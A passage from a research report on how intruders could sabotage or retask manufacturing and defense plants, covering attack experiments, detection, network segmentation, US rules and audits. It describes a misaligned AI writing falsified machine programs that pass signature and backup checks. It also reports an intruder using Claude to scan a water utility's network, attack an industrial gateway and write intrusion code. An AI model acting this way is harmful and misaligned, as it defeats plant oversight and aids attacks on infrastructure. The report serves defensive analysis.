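A printer has no such limit, but it can't change the plastic on its spool. *dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2016), a study of printed drone propellers, found that one common plastic could not withstand the heat of the drone's motors. An intruder who sent a propeller design to a printer loaded with that plastic would get a useless propeller. Printed metal parts also commonly need further work, such as support removal, treatment under heat and pressure, and final machining. Functional parts usually get an ultrasonic or similar test.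 Each step gives somebody a chance to notice an unfamiliar shape.

Hybrid machines ease some of these limits. One at Texas A&M University combines milling and grinding tools, a measuring probe and a metal-printing head, so a single program can both add and remove metal. Mahesh and colleagues also note that many small manufacturers rely on general-purpose machines so that they can make one-off parts. An altered program could make a wider range of parts in such a shop than on a dedicated line, though fewer of them. The staff there are also more used to unfamiliar shapes.

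### Experiments that weakened parts

Belikovetsky and colleagues simulated an intruder taking over the home computer of a hobbyist who prints replacement propellers for his drone. They replaced the design file with one that had a small defect inside the propeller, hidden from visual inspection.

The researchers needed several attempts to find a defect that worked. They first drilled holes in a normal propeller, but to their surprise it still ran at full speed. They then printed a series of altered designs and tested each on a drone of the victim's model. Some changes had no useful effect, and others made the propeller break within seconds of normal use, which was too soon for their purpose.

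In the laboratory, a normal propeller ran at more than 15,000 rpm for over five minutes. An altered one broke at 10,457 rpm after about ten seconds. Both the lift on a blade and the outward pull on it rise roughly with the square of the speed:

(10,457 ÷ 15,000)² ≈ 0.49

The altered propeller broke under about half the load that the normal one carried. The researchers then flew a drone with one altered propeller and three normal ones. It flew for 1 minute 43 seconds, and the altered propeller broke on its fourth rapid climb. The fall destroyed a motor and the camera.

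One flight is little evidence of how well an intruder could time such a failure, but it does show that a changed file can destroy a product after it leaves the printer. The researchers had the same printer and drone as their victim, and still needed repeated tests to make a propeller fail at roughly the right moment. This trial and error matters more for retasking, which needs more precision than sabotage.

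Around 2014 a team led by Virginia Tech tested whether people would notice an altered part. In *Securing Manufacturing Systems*, Camelio and White describe seven teams of engineering students who each designed, machined and tested a standard bar, which a testing machine pulls until it breaks. The students didn't know that malware on the mill's computer was replacing their programs. The altered program changed the bar's thickness by 0.02 inches (0.5 mm) and reduced its outline by 0.05 inches (1.3 mm).

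The bar seems to have had an intended cross-section of 0.5 by 0.2 inches. If both changes made it smaller, its area fell to:

(0.45 × 0.18) ÷ (0.50 × 0.20) = 0.81

That is a 19% loss, which matches the drop in performance that *Cyber-Physical System Security for Advanced Manufacturing* (Camelio, White and colleagues) gives for the exercise.

Three of the seven teams noticed nothing, even when the organizers prompted them with calipers. The other four found something wrong once they had instructions to measure the bar. Two blamed a computer fault, such as an old file left on the machine, one wrongly suspected its own design, and one had no explanation. The published results record no team that suspected tampering.

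These were students, and experienced machinists might have done better. But the researchers chose this bar because its strength is well known, which should make a change hard to hide. The exercise also shows a weakness of independent measurement that the earlier comparison of instruments left out. Four teams found the discrepancy with a caliper but attributed it to an accident.

In the same project, the team altered design files to put small internal gaps in 3D-printed bars. The bars broke at the gaps, under a load 14% lower than normal. In a separate test, the team tampered with a measuring machine's software so that it reported false dimensions, all within tolerance.

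### The robot in Milan and the machine tools

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, a 2017 study by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano and Trend Micro, tested a six-axis ABB robot arm that lifts up to 6 kg. The arm cost about $75,000 with its cage, controller and installation. The researchers tried to make the robot less accurate, mislead its operator and damage the arm.

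For the accuracy test, they changed a setting that controls how strongly one joint corrects its errors, then had the arm move in a straight line. Its path was off by less than 2 mm. An error that size could ruin a precisely machined part, but it would hardly matter when a robot is dropping batteries into a box.

In the second test, Quarta and colleagues altered the handheld unit an operator uses to control the robot. Its screen showed the motors off and the robot in manual mode when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. A worker who believed the screen might have walked up to an arm that was free to move. The emergency stop on this model runs through an electrical circuit that users cannot program, so it did not depend on the screen. The researchers were more worried about newer robots that work beside people without a cage, because software handles more of those robots'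 safety functions.

The researchers did not run the damage test on the robot arm, an expensive machine. They prepared settings that should have driven its joints past their physical limits and showed them to a technician who normally operates the robot. He agreed that the result would be destructive, but his judgment is weaker evidence than the other two tests.

The manufacturer has since fixed most of the flaws that gave the researchers control. They tested only one model, though they argue that robots from the leading makers share a similar design.

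According to RIT (2023), a technical university in New York State, Trend Micro's 2022 study of computer-controlled machine tools from Haas, Heidenhain, Fanuc and Okuma showed that an intruder could change the program or a cutter's stored dimensions on all four. Cutters wear down, so a machine stores a correction for each one. Trend Micro's *Uncovering Security Blind Spots in CNC Machines* gives the example of a correction longer than the cutter, which would leave the mill cutting air. The study also found that an intruder could halt production on controllers from two vendors by setting off false alarms.

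### Why none of them made a different product

These experiments broke, weakened or misplaced parts, stopped machines or misled operators. None made a different product that somebody could use.

The lack of a demonstration is partly due to the questions the researchers asked. They were worried about sabotage, and a loss of strength is easy to measure. Also, no one needs an experiment to show that a printer can make another part. The lack of a demonstration is therefore not strong evidence that an intruder couldn't do it.

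The physical obstacles are better evidence. If a drone plant printed its own motor mounts and an intruder replaced the file with a mount for another drone, the printer would make the new mounts without difficulty. But the worker removing them would see the wrong shape, and if he missed it, the motors wouldn't fit at the next station. An altered mount could pass only if it still fitted the motor and the frame, which leaves the intruder little room to make anything new.

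Another of Camelio and White's experiments came closest to retasking. They altered a printed part so that it had an internal cavity, paused the printer halfway, placed a radio tag in the cavity and let the printer finish. The tag still worked, and the plastic around it did not measurably weaken the signal. The finished part had a function that its original design lacked and that an intruder might want. But a person had to insert the tag, because software could only make room for it.

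An intruder could do more with robots on a line that already builds several models, because the fixtures and parts for each are there. The intruder could have a robot weld the pattern for one model instead of another. This resembles changing the product mix through the MES and would face the same checks on parts and stock.

### Checking a machine against its program

A machine that follows its program makes predictable sounds, vibrations and magnetic fields, and draws a predictable current. Researchers have used these signals to detect machines that deviate from their programs. The method resembles the residual alarm, but uses extra sensors that play no part in running the machine.

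Yu and colleagues fitted a desktop printer with four microphones, three vibration sensors, three magnetic sensors and a current sensor. They trained software to estimate the printer's movements from these signals, then compared the estimates with the program. The data came from several prints and had 60,959 rows of 18,276 measurements each. The software identified which axis was moving 99.17% of the time and estimated speed with 96.64% accuracy. Overall, it detected changes with 98.15% accuracy.

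Most of those changes were synthetic. Yu and colleagues kept the recordings from normal prints and edited the programs, so the two no longer matched. This makes it easy to create thousands of test cases, but it doesn't show how the sensors would respond to a real altered print. They tested only two real altered prints, a gear and a wrench, and the system caught both. The changes were visible to the naked eye. The researchers say they made them obvious for demonstration and that an intruder could hide similar changes inside a part.

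Highly accurate software can also raise many false alarms. If it misjudged 1.85% of the rows in an unaltered print, it would wrongly flag about 185 rows in a print of 10,000. An operator could not stop the machine for each one and would have to judge the print as a whole.

The system's most important gap is that it looks for tampering inside the printer and assumes the program it receives is genuine. In the propeller experiment, the researchers altered the file before it reached the printer. The printer followed the altered file, so its sounds would have matched and the system would have reported nothing wrong. The system would detect such a change only if it compared the sounds with a copy of the program from a computer the intruder couldn't reach.

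Another approach is to search the files themselves. *Needle in a Haystack* (Beckwith, Naicker and colleagues, 2021) describes an exercise in which a team used statistics and machine learning to look for altered printer programs. The team found both altered designs in a set of 180, and 50 of the 60 altered designs in a set of 4,320.

*Securing Smart Manufacturing* (2025) compares three ways to spot unusual behavior in machine tools. The simplest follows a rolling average of recent readings. Dynamic time warping lines up two recordings that run at slightly different speeds, so that a slower cut does not look like a different one. The third uses a neural network trained to reproduce normal recordings, which reproduces abnormal ones poorly. Some methods were very effective against particular attacks, while others worked against a wider range. A plant that doesn't know which attack to expect would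 probably need more than one method.

Assembly is harder to monitor than printing, and it matters most for drones. Kokhahi and Li (2023), in *GLHAD*, point out that most research on multistage production concerns 3D printing and that its methods don't carry over to assembly. They consider a line in which each station adjusts its work to measurements from the station before. False measurements at one station may cause no visible fault there but spoil the product further along. Their method uses the pattern of errors along the whole line to find the station where the false data entered. They have demonstrated it only on a simple linear system, which is much more orderly than a line of workers soldering by hand.

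More sensors can also bring practical problems. The high-speed camera on the Texas A&M machine produced 110 gigabytes of data in a two-minute run, a rate of 3.3 terabytes an hour. Mahesh and colleagues suggest that factories without enough computing power send such data to the cloud, but that would put the evidence on the same networks an intruder might use.

A recent project led by the engineer Rajiv Malhotra aims to keep production going during an attack. It uses digital twins, which Rutgers University describes as software models that run alongside the real process and cover the part's design, the machine's firmware and the planning of the work. Malhotra argues that the usual response, shutting down and repairing the software, can take weeks. Steiner (2026) reports that the approach is meant particularly for critical parts in national security and infrastructure. If it works as intended,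 it would help against retasking as well as sabotage, because the plant would keep making what its owner ordered. That would depend on the twins having a reference copy that the intruder had not changed.

### Programs that arrive over a network or come from an AI

Manufacturers already connected robots to networks for programming and maintenance when Quarta and colleagues did their study. One car plant linked all 259 of its robots to central control and monitoring systems. ABB offered a web interface that let other software communicate with its controllers, and ran a forum where users exchanged add-ins and 3D models. Some vendors could also connect remotely to customers' robots. All of these save technicians trips to the machine, but an altered program could also arrive through any of them.

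Quarta and colleagues also sent a survey to 50 robotics specialists and received 20 replies. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 30% had robots that were accessible from the internet, 28% did not restrict access to the controllers, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. In many cases nobody was accountable for changes to a robot's program. These percentages are a poor guide to weapons plants because they are nearly a decade old and come from few respondents, some of them academics.

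Later warnings suggest the problem persists, at least for smaller equipment. Washington State University's *Cybersecurity in Advanced Manufacturing* (2026) lists thousands of publicly exposed installations of a 3D-printer control program that still use default passwords. Most probably belong to hobbyists and small workshops, but small drone makers may well use the same kind of printer.

Programming by AI would also make it harder to detect tampering by comparing a machine's program with the original file. Mahesh and colleagues describe a machine whose monitoring software can send revised instructions during a job, for example to reduce a laser's power when the metal melts too much. They expect that processing the sensor data quickly enough may require AI. The program on such a machine would differ from the original file for good reasons, and the differences would vary from one part to the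 next.

If a misaligned AI system wrote the whole program, there would be no trustworthy version to compare it with. The machine's behavior would match the file, the offline backup would contain the same false instructions, and a digital signature would correctly show that the file came from the plant's approved system.

Engineers would have to compare the program with something people had specified, such as the drawing of the part. This is fairly straightforward for a machine tool. A separate computer can simulate the cutter's path and check the resulting shape against the drawing. It is harder for a robot, because a drawing of the finished assembly doesn't show how the arm should move, how tightly it should grip or where it should put a rejected unit. If the same AI had also drawn the part, the engineers would have only the customer's requirements to check against.

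## How well defense plants are separated from other networks

The researchers who altered drill settings, propellers and robots already had access to the machines' software, but someone attacking a weapons plant would first have to get it. How hard that is depends largely on segmentation, which means dividing a plant's networks so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Very little about segmentation at weapons plants is public. US rules leave much factory equipment unexamined, and the published audits mostly cover military bases and repair shops.

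### Four ways to separate a plant

An air-gapped plant network has no wired or wireless connection to any other network, so data get in only when somebody carries them in. An intruder on the internet can't send commands to such a plant or watch what it is doing, so malware inside it has to work from instructions written in advance, as Stuxnet did.

A firewalled zone is a group of machines behind a device that lets through only listed kinds of traffic. In the drone plant, the firewall around the assembly line might accept messages from the MES and reject everything from the email server. But the firewall mainly checks a message's source and type, so an instruction to build 600 drones would pass if it came from the right computer, even if the army had ordered 500.

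A buffer network, which engineers often call a demilitarized zone, sits between the office and plant networks. Each side exchanges data with servers in the buffer and never directly with the other side. Office staff might read a copy of the historian there. An intruder who had taken over an office computer would also have to take over one of those servers, then find a way from it into the plant.

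A one-way gateway is hardware that carries data in only one direction, for example an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Office staff can use it to see production figures but can't send anything back through it.

| Separation | What it stops | What can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Remote commands, and reports back to the intruder | Files on a laptop or USB drive |
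| Firewalled zone | Traffic that is not on the list | False data in a permitted message |
| Buffer network | Direct connections between office and plant | Whatever the plant collects from the buffer servers |
| One-way gateway, facing out | Anything sent toward the plant through it | Orders, recipes and updates, which need another route |

These barriers work better against sabotage than against a false order. A plant can do without remote access to its motors, but it needs orders, recipes and firmware from outside, and a false order looks the same as a genuine one. Staff could prevent this by typing each order into the MES from a signed sheet of paper, though this would add some work and cause a few typing errors.

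### What crosses the boundary

People and data cross the boundary of even a well-separated plant for good reasons. Equipment makers maintain their machines by connecting remotely or by sending a technician with a laptop. Plant engineers carry laptops between the office and the shop floor, and use USB drives to load programs onto machines that have no network connection. Software updates come from vendors, so the plant depends on each vendor's security, as SolarWinds' customers did. Cloud services, which run on another company's computers, might collect readings to predict when a motor will fail, and some also send settings back.

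NIST tested commercial security products on its two laboratory plants in 11 scenarios. In one, an employee unknowingly brought in malware on a USB drive. In another, a remote computer had permission to connect to the plant but was already infected. In both cases, the malware enters through an authorized person's access, so the intruder doesn't have to break through the boundary.

Refusing updates is not a safe answer. According to the Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, many computers on plant networks run old operating systems because the control software needs a particular version. Their owners keep them away from routine updates, scans and antivirus software, since a change could interrupt the process. Known flaws therefore stay open, and the plant relies even more on its outer boundary. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since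 September 2025.)

NIST calls air gapping "no longer an effective security strategy", and the Department of War warns that isolated systems can create a false sense of security. Still, an air gap would have stopped the intruders who manipulated operators' displays in 2026, because they reached the controllers over the internet. The warnings apply best to plants whose staff believe their systems are isolated even though laptops and USB drives go in and out every week.

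### What US rules ask of factory equipment

NIST's 2023 guide to operational technology security, SP 800-82, covers factory equipment in the most detail. It recommends dividing networks into zones, with a buffer between the office and the plant. A private manufacturer doesn't have to follow it unless a contract or regulator requires it, and NIST does not inspect factories.

Many defense suppliers' contracts require them to follow another NIST publication, SP 800-171. It protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but unclassified government information such as technical drawings of a weapon part. A company may put the computers that hold CUI on a separate network and apply the requirements only there. The requirements mainly protect confidentiality, so they may not stop an intruder who changes a quantity in the MES from 500 to 600 without opening a drawing.

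The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's program for checking that suppliers meet these requirements. According to the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, CMMC began to apply to contracts on 10 November 2025 and will apply fully from 10 November 2028, when companies without the required certification will be ineligible for contract awards. The firm expects the rule to affect hundreds of thousands of companies. CMMC has three levels. At Level 2, the contract determines whether the company assesses itself or an independent assessor does.

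The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) determines how much of a factory the assessor examines. Computers that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) must meet every requirement. Operational technology counts as a specialized asset, meaning equipment that can hold CUI but that the company cannot fully secure. The company has to list this equipment, show it on a network diagram and describe in its security plan how it manages the risks. The assessor reads the plan but does not check the equipment against the other requirements.

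Test equipment is in the same category. At the drone plant, an assessor would examine the office computer that holds the drawings, but would only read about the controllers that run the line and the station that passes or fails each drone. This is defensible because the program is meant to protect secrets, and forcing office-style security onto old controllers could stop production. But it means assessors don't check the equipment that an intruder would most want to alter.

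Level 2 also doesn't require a company to separate its factory floor from its offices. The guide requires separation only for equipment that a company wants to leave out of the assessment. That equipment must be unable to hold CUI, and a physical or logical barrier must separate it from the computers that do. A firewall can be a logical barrier. Machines count as physically separate if people can move data to them only by hand, for example on a USB drive. The company must be ready to justify the exclusion but doesn't have to document the equipment, so well-separated machines can receive the least scrutiny.

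Level 3, for the most sensitive programs, is stricter. Department of Defense assessors make limited checks of specialized assets against the Level 2 requirements and assess them against all the Level 3 requirements. ND-ISAC, a group through which defense companies share security information, explains that one Level 3 requirement deals directly with specialized assets, and that companies need to isolate some of these devices from the internet.

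The Pentagon has other rules for equipment it owns. Its zero-trust guidance, from November 2025, is based on the principle that users and devices should not get access just because they are already inside a network. The network keeps checking who they are and gives each of them only the access their work requires. The guidance's minimum set of activities should stop an intruder in one part of a network from moving to another, but it would do little about a contractor or an AI system that already has permission to change production.

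This guidance covers only the department's own manufacturing controls, so it doesn't apply to a private drone maker's equipment. It also excludes the OT inside weapons and defense critical infrastructure, meaning assets whose loss would debilitate the armed forces. The department plans separate guidance for both. Officials decide which assets count as critical, so an important ammunition plant could conceivably be excluded while the separate guidance is pending. System owners may also skip an activity that doesn't suit their system if they record the reason.

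Two other policies are relevant to government plants. The Department of Defense's security requirements for control systems cover those that contractors run on its behalf, but they do not apply retroactively to equipment already in use. The department expects owners to follow them, where feasible, when they upgrade. A U.S. Army (2025) policy requires a full risk assessment and formal authorization for OT that is vital to national security or connects to an outside network. It covers OT in the industrial base, among other categories.

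### What auditors found

The Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), came closest to auditing factory equipment when it examined 3D printers. Its *Audit of the Cybersecurity of Department of Defense Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2021) covered 73 printers and 46 computers at five sites, down from a planned nine because the pandemic stopped most travel. The five included a Marine force, a Navy repair center and the Walter Reed military hospital. None was a weapons factory, and the auditors did not choose them at random, so the results can't be projected onto other sites.

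All five sites generally managed user accounts, passwords and locked doors well, but they did worse at maintaining their computers. Of the 46 computers, 35 lacked an up-to-date operating system and 32 were not regularly scanned for weaknesses. At some sites, staff also did not label, track or secure the USB drives and similar devices they used with 18 computers and 27 printers.

Officials had wrongly classed the printers as stand-alone systems and concluded that they needed no security authorization. None of the five sites had identified which networks and devices connected to its printers. Officials did not know that a printer is not stand-alone if it connects to a local network, the internet or a USB drive. None of the systems had an authorization when the auditors visited, though officials had begun the process for some.

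The users said they saw the printers as tools. Navy engineers said they treated the printers like their milling and welding machines, which they did not think needed cybersecurity. If that attitude is common, it probably extends to much of the equipment in a weapons plant.

The department's chief information officer argued that no new guidance was necessary because existing instructions already covered every system, including printers. DoD OIG accepted that but replied that the rules had not worked, because the printers' owners didn't think of them as information systems. Several sites updated or discarded old computers after the visits.

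No public audit appears to cover network segmentation at an ammunition plant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has studied the ammunition plants that the Army owns and companies operate, but its *Army Ammunition* is about how the Army manages them and learns from experience. The inspector general's 2026 report on artillery shells, covered in Stars and Stripes (Vandiver, 2026), is about output.

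A contract notice archived at SAM Daily (2021) shows that the Army wanted American Ordnance, the operating company of the Iowa Army Ammunition Plant, to establish how its information systems were arranged, recommend improvements and build "a more resilient, managed Operational Technology (OT) network". The notice refers to an agreement that ran through 2018, so its text may be several years older than the archived copy. The request suggests that the Army did not have a complete picture of the network, though an owner can also order such a study for a well-protected plant. It is not public whether the company finished the work or what it found.

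There is more evidence about the systems that supply power, water and heating to military bases. Military Times (2015) reported a GAO warning that many bases used the same type of control system that Stuxnet had attacked, and that intruders could use such systems to reach other networks. In 2017, DoD OIG reported that cybersecurity managers for Cheyenne Mountain and Scott Air Force Base had not fully put in place the controls that protect these systems. The department had no tailored set of security controls for them at the time, but has since written one for building systems and another for manufacturing.

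Later audits looked at whether officials had fixed known weaknesses. DoD OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommended that the Navy first establish who owned each control system and who was responsible for its risks. In May 2025, DoD OIG still listed all four parts of the recommendation as open.

A year later, DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) followed up at five of the 29 installations the NSA had assessed between July 2019 and September 2021. The Air Force had made progress but had left some weaknesses open, and all five bases lacked staff with the expertise to fix them. Some systems belonged to another part of the military. Officials assumed the NSA had included these by mistake and did not make sure their owners knew about the weaknesses. The published version blacks out the number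 of weaknesses, so readers can't tell whether the bases had fixed most of them or only a few.

These audits provide little evidence about production lines, because a base's water pumps differ from a shell press and the companies that run plants have their own security staff. They do show that a weakness can remain unfixed for years after it is discovered. The Air Force promised to finish its corrections by the end of 2026. Its audit was the second in a series, after the Navy's. An audit of the Army, which owns the ammunition plants, would be more useful here.

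### Industry figures and exposed controllers

Most figures on attacks against factories come from companies that sell security products or insurance. TechTarget's *News brief* collects several for 2025. TXOne Networks, a security vendor, traced 96% of operational technology (OT) incidents to a breach of office IT. Forescout, another vendor, counted 84% more attacks on industrial communication protocols than the year before. The insurer Resilience reported that ransomware attacks on manufacturers rose 61%, compared with 46% across all sectors.

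The TXOne figure may not mean that intruders usually cross from the office to the machines, which is the reading that would matter most for segmentation. Dragos, which also sells industrial security, describes a typical attack in which criminals encrypt the MES and ERP servers and production stops without anyone touching a controller. Attacks like this, and the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown, could appear in a count of OT incidents traced to IT even if the attackers never crossed the boundary around the controllers.

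Dragos counted 1,171 ransomware attacks on manufacturers in 2024. It also tracks a group that emails malicious documents to defense manufacturers to steal passwords. A stolen password could help an intruder cross a network boundary through an approved connection, but Dragos reports no altered production. The Internet Security Alliance's *National Defense Cyber Threat Report* claims that many OT networks lack modern segmentation but doesn't say how many. The Alliance is an industry group that lobbies on regulation. Its complaint that compliance rules put secrecy ahead of production matches how CMMC treats plant equipment.

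Jacobs reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that in 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found more than 5,200 Rockwell Automation controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. About three-quarters of them, or roughly 3,900, were on US networks.

The count is a poor guide to weapons plants. The reported victims of the 2026 campaign came from other sectors, such as water and energy. A water utility has reason to connect controllers over public networks because its wells, tanks and pumps are spread across a region, often with nobody on site. A weapons plant has less reason to do so, since most of its equipment is inside one fence. The count also covers only one manufacturer, and a scan cannot reliably show who owns a controller or what it runs.

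A scan can also make plants look safer than they are, because it finds only devices that answer directly from the internet. It would miss a controller that an intruder could reach only through a vendor's maintenance connection or an office computer on a linked network. So even a scan that found no weapons plants would not show that the plants were well separated from other networks.

### Differences among plants

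| Kind of plant | What probably separates it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned ammunition plant | Old, manual machines, though the Army is connecting them | Army articles, funding announcements, one contract notice |
| Large contractor | Specialist staff and money for segmentation | Almost none about factory floors |
| Small supplier | Little automation, often few network barriers | General advice and surveys |
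| New software-centered plant | Whatever zones its designers built in | None |

Old equipment gives government ammunition plants some protection from cyberattack. According to an Army article on DVIDS, the military's media service, many of their machines were safe because they were manual and had no network connection. *Supporting the digital foundation for the Army’s Organic Industrial Base transformation* (Nash, 2026) describes a 15-year plan, costing more than $18 billion, to modernize 23 depots, arsenals and ammunition plants. This protection is shrinking because the Army wants to add robots, AI and data analysis, which all need a network.

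The Army is also spending money on protection, including a $15 million award from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. According to the fund's *Critical infrastructure cyber protection*, these sites have an estimated 500,000 devices and 28,000 employees, though the fund counts 26 sites, not 23. Federal News Network's *Army's $15M TMF award bolsters new strategy for securing operational technology* reports that officials worried about hacking and tampering at plants that make explosives and ammunition. The award works out to about $30 per device. The Army may well be spending more from its own budget, but the award is very small compared with the modernization plan.

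Pressure to produce could also delay security work. Vandiver reports that the Army was making about 36,000 shells of 155 mm ammunition a month as of March 2026, against a goal of 100,000 by October 2025. He attributes the gap largely to a new $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, which had not produced any shells that met the Army's specifications. Managers that far behind schedule have reason to put off any network change that would stop a production line.

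Large contractors can afford specialists and have the most to lose from a breach, so their plants are probably better separated than most. There is almost no public evidence for this. Known breaches mostly involve other parts of the business. The Internet Security Alliance cites a ransomware attack that disrupted Boeing's parts distribution, but this does not show whether the attackers could have reached an assembly line. But large companies also have more suppliers, maintenance contracts and data links to manage.

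NIST describes small manufacturers as prime targets because they have more to steal than an individual and weaker security than a large company. Many can't dedicate trained staff to security. The Department of War advises businesses to start by accurately listing their equipment, then strictly control access and limit movement within the network. A small drone workshop uses little software in assembly, but the same laptop might receive email, hold the source code and load the firmware, with no separation between office work and the step that determines how a drone behaves.

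In new plants built around software, machines, stock records and designs share data. These links let a plant switch products faster, but they would also help an intruder. Designers can plan zones, signed recipes and separate records from the start, which is much cheaper than adding them to a 1940s ammunition plant. No public evidence shows how far companies have done so.

Public evidence is even thinner outside the United States, where no audit of a weapons plant's networks seems to have been published. Natanz remains the best-documented case of malware getting into a sensitive plant whose controllers were kept off the internet. For ordinary manufacturing, Dragos describes the 2019 ransomware attack on Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, which encrypted the company's MES and ERP systems and forced its plants to use manual procedures. An intruder who wanted to change what a factory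 makes would seek access to the same two systems.

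## Process knowledge and what AI adds

An intruder who gets past a plant's network barriers can send commands to its machines, but getting a chosen physical result is harder. The intruder has to find the right device, send commands it will accept, and know what each value does to the equipment and material at that plant. This last requirement is process knowledge, and the intruder can learn little of it from the controllers.

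The controller of the drone plant's curing oven might store the numbers 120 and 45, which the engineers know are the temperature in °C and the curing time in minutes. An intruder who sees only the numbers might mistake 45 for a fan speed. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* explains that Modbus, a common protocol for industrial devices, has no directory of what the stored values mean. Each plant arranges them in its own way, so an outsider needs the plant's documents or earlier reconnaissance, as Stuxnet's makers did at Natanz.

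### A wrecked refrigeration system and a failed water attack

Two cases that became public in 2026 show how much difference this knowledge makes.

In one case, an intruder destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer that used carbon dioxide for refrigeration. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the intruder switched certain valves to manual control and fixed them open, flooding the compressors, which are built for gas, with liquid carbon dioxide. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the controller's credentials. Engineers took most of a week to rebuild because the new compressors did not match the old ones, so they had to rework the whole system.

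According to ThreatCluster's *The War Between Wars*, the first sign of the attack was a rise in temperature in the cold rooms, where food was going bad. Engineers suspected a failed compressor, then found that someone had deliberately changed the controllers' set points, safety limits and valve positions. The security company Profero, which handled the response, attributes the campaign to Cyber Isnaad Front, a name it says the Iranian state uses as cover. Anomali's *Iranian Cyber Operations Enter Most Dangerous Phase*, a vendor's blog post, says the intruder left no malware.

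Help Net Security argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, and that the scarce skill was refrigeration engineering. The changes to the safety limits suggest a plan, but the damage alone doesn't prove that the intruder had this skill, since pushing every valve to its extreme might also have broken something.

Attacking some equipment takes little process knowledge. SecurityWeek reports that a cyberattack on refrigeration controllers set refrigerators and freezers to defrost in hundreds of French supermarkets. Defrosting is a normal function of a freezer, so the attackers probably needed to know very little about refrigeration.

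The second case is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a copy surfaced on 29 June 2025, days after a war between Israel and Iran. The security company Darktrace published an analysis in April 2026. The malware was built to raise the chlorine level and the pressure at a desalination plant. It first checks whether it has reached a suitable target, but a mistake in the check makes it delete itself before the sabotage begins.

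Experts disagree about how dangerous a repaired version would be. Darktrace thought it could have done real damage. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* rejects this, saying the program looks for files and processes that don't exist at any desalination plant and that a language model probably invented their names. Nozomi Networks independently reached a similar conclusion and thinks ZionSiphon may be a mock-up. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* gives the idea more credit, saying the malware's developers understood which parts of a water plant to disrupt, but it found no code that could have disrupted them directly through the controllers.

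Dragos and Nozomi Networks have the better argument because they give specific reasons why the later steps would fail too. ZionSiphon infers what a stored number means from its size, so it can make the same mistake as the intruder who takes the curing time for a fan speed. Nozomi contrasts this with Industroyer2, electricity-network malware whose code contained the details of one particular network.

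Equipment capacity limits what even a correct command can do. Nozomi gives the example of a pump sized to add two parts per million of a chemical to a flow of 10 million gallons (about 38 million liters) a day, which takes roughly 76 kg of the chemical. Reaching 1,000 parts per million would take about 38 tonnes a day, 500 times the pump's normal dose, and no setting could make it deliver that much. The plant's staff and safety interlocks would also be obstacles.

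Dragos estimates that a working version of ZionSiphon would take months of research into desalination and the chosen victim, and probably a break-in at that victim to collect information. But it is weak evidence about what AI can do now, because if a language model did help write it, that model dates from mid-2025 at the latest, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Does retasking take more knowledge than sabotage?

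A saboteur needs to get one setting badly wrong, while someone who wants usable goods has to get every setting right. Suppose a recipe has ten settings, and an intruder who understands the process moderately well has an 80% chance of choosing each one correctly. If the choices are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The same intruder would spoil the batch 89% of the time, which is enough for sabotage. Even an intruder who got each setting right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. These figures are invented, and real settings affect one another, but the example shows why an intruder can know enough for sabotage and far too little for production. An intruder could improve by trial and error, as the researchers with the printed propellers did, but in a working plant each failed trial leaves scrap that staff would have to account for.

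This argument assumes that the intruder has to write the recipe. In several forms of retasking, the plant's engineers have already written it.

| Change | What the intruder must know about the process |
|---|---|
| Crude sabotage, like the open valves | One condition the equipment can't survive |
| Disguised sabotage, like Stuxnet | The plant's layout, its machines' limits and what staff expect to see |
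| 100 extra drones | Almost nothing |
| 100 drones of another existing model | Which recipe makes that model |
| Altered firmware | How the drone works, but little about the factory |
| A lower curing temperature that still gives a usable frame | How the material behaves across a range of temperatures |
| A new product | Nearly everything its designers and engineers know |

The claim that retasking needs more process knowledge holds only for a changed specification or a new product. Ordering 100 extra drones takes much less process knowledge than Stuxnet did, because the line already makes that drone well. Maggi and Pogliani's test in Milan showed this on a small scale, since changing a 2 to a 1 made the drill follow another routine that the programmers had already tested.

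These easier forms require knowledge of the business instead. The intruder has to know what orders look like, which quantities are normal, who approves purchases and where finished goods wait for collection. Much of this information is in emails, contracts and ERP records, which a language model can read far more easily than it can work out the physics of an oven.

### The water utility in Monterrey

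An attack on a Mexican water utility shows most clearly how AI has helped an intruder look for industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the technical work. The security company Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files. Dragos examined more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, for *AI in the Breach*.

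One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. By January the intruder was in its office network and had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to survey the network. Claude found a server running a gateway, software that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers. Dragos found no sign that the intruder knew much about industrial systems or had set out to attack any, but Claude recognized what the gateway was for and rated it an important target.

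Claude studied the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of passwords to get through it, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the equipment on the other side.

Claude also wrote the main program for the intrusion, a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, and improved it when parts failed. In two days it turned a basic system for controlling infected computers into one of professional quality. According to Dragos, all the methods were publicly known, but Claude made the work faster. It identified the gateway within hours, which usually takes a human intruder much longer.

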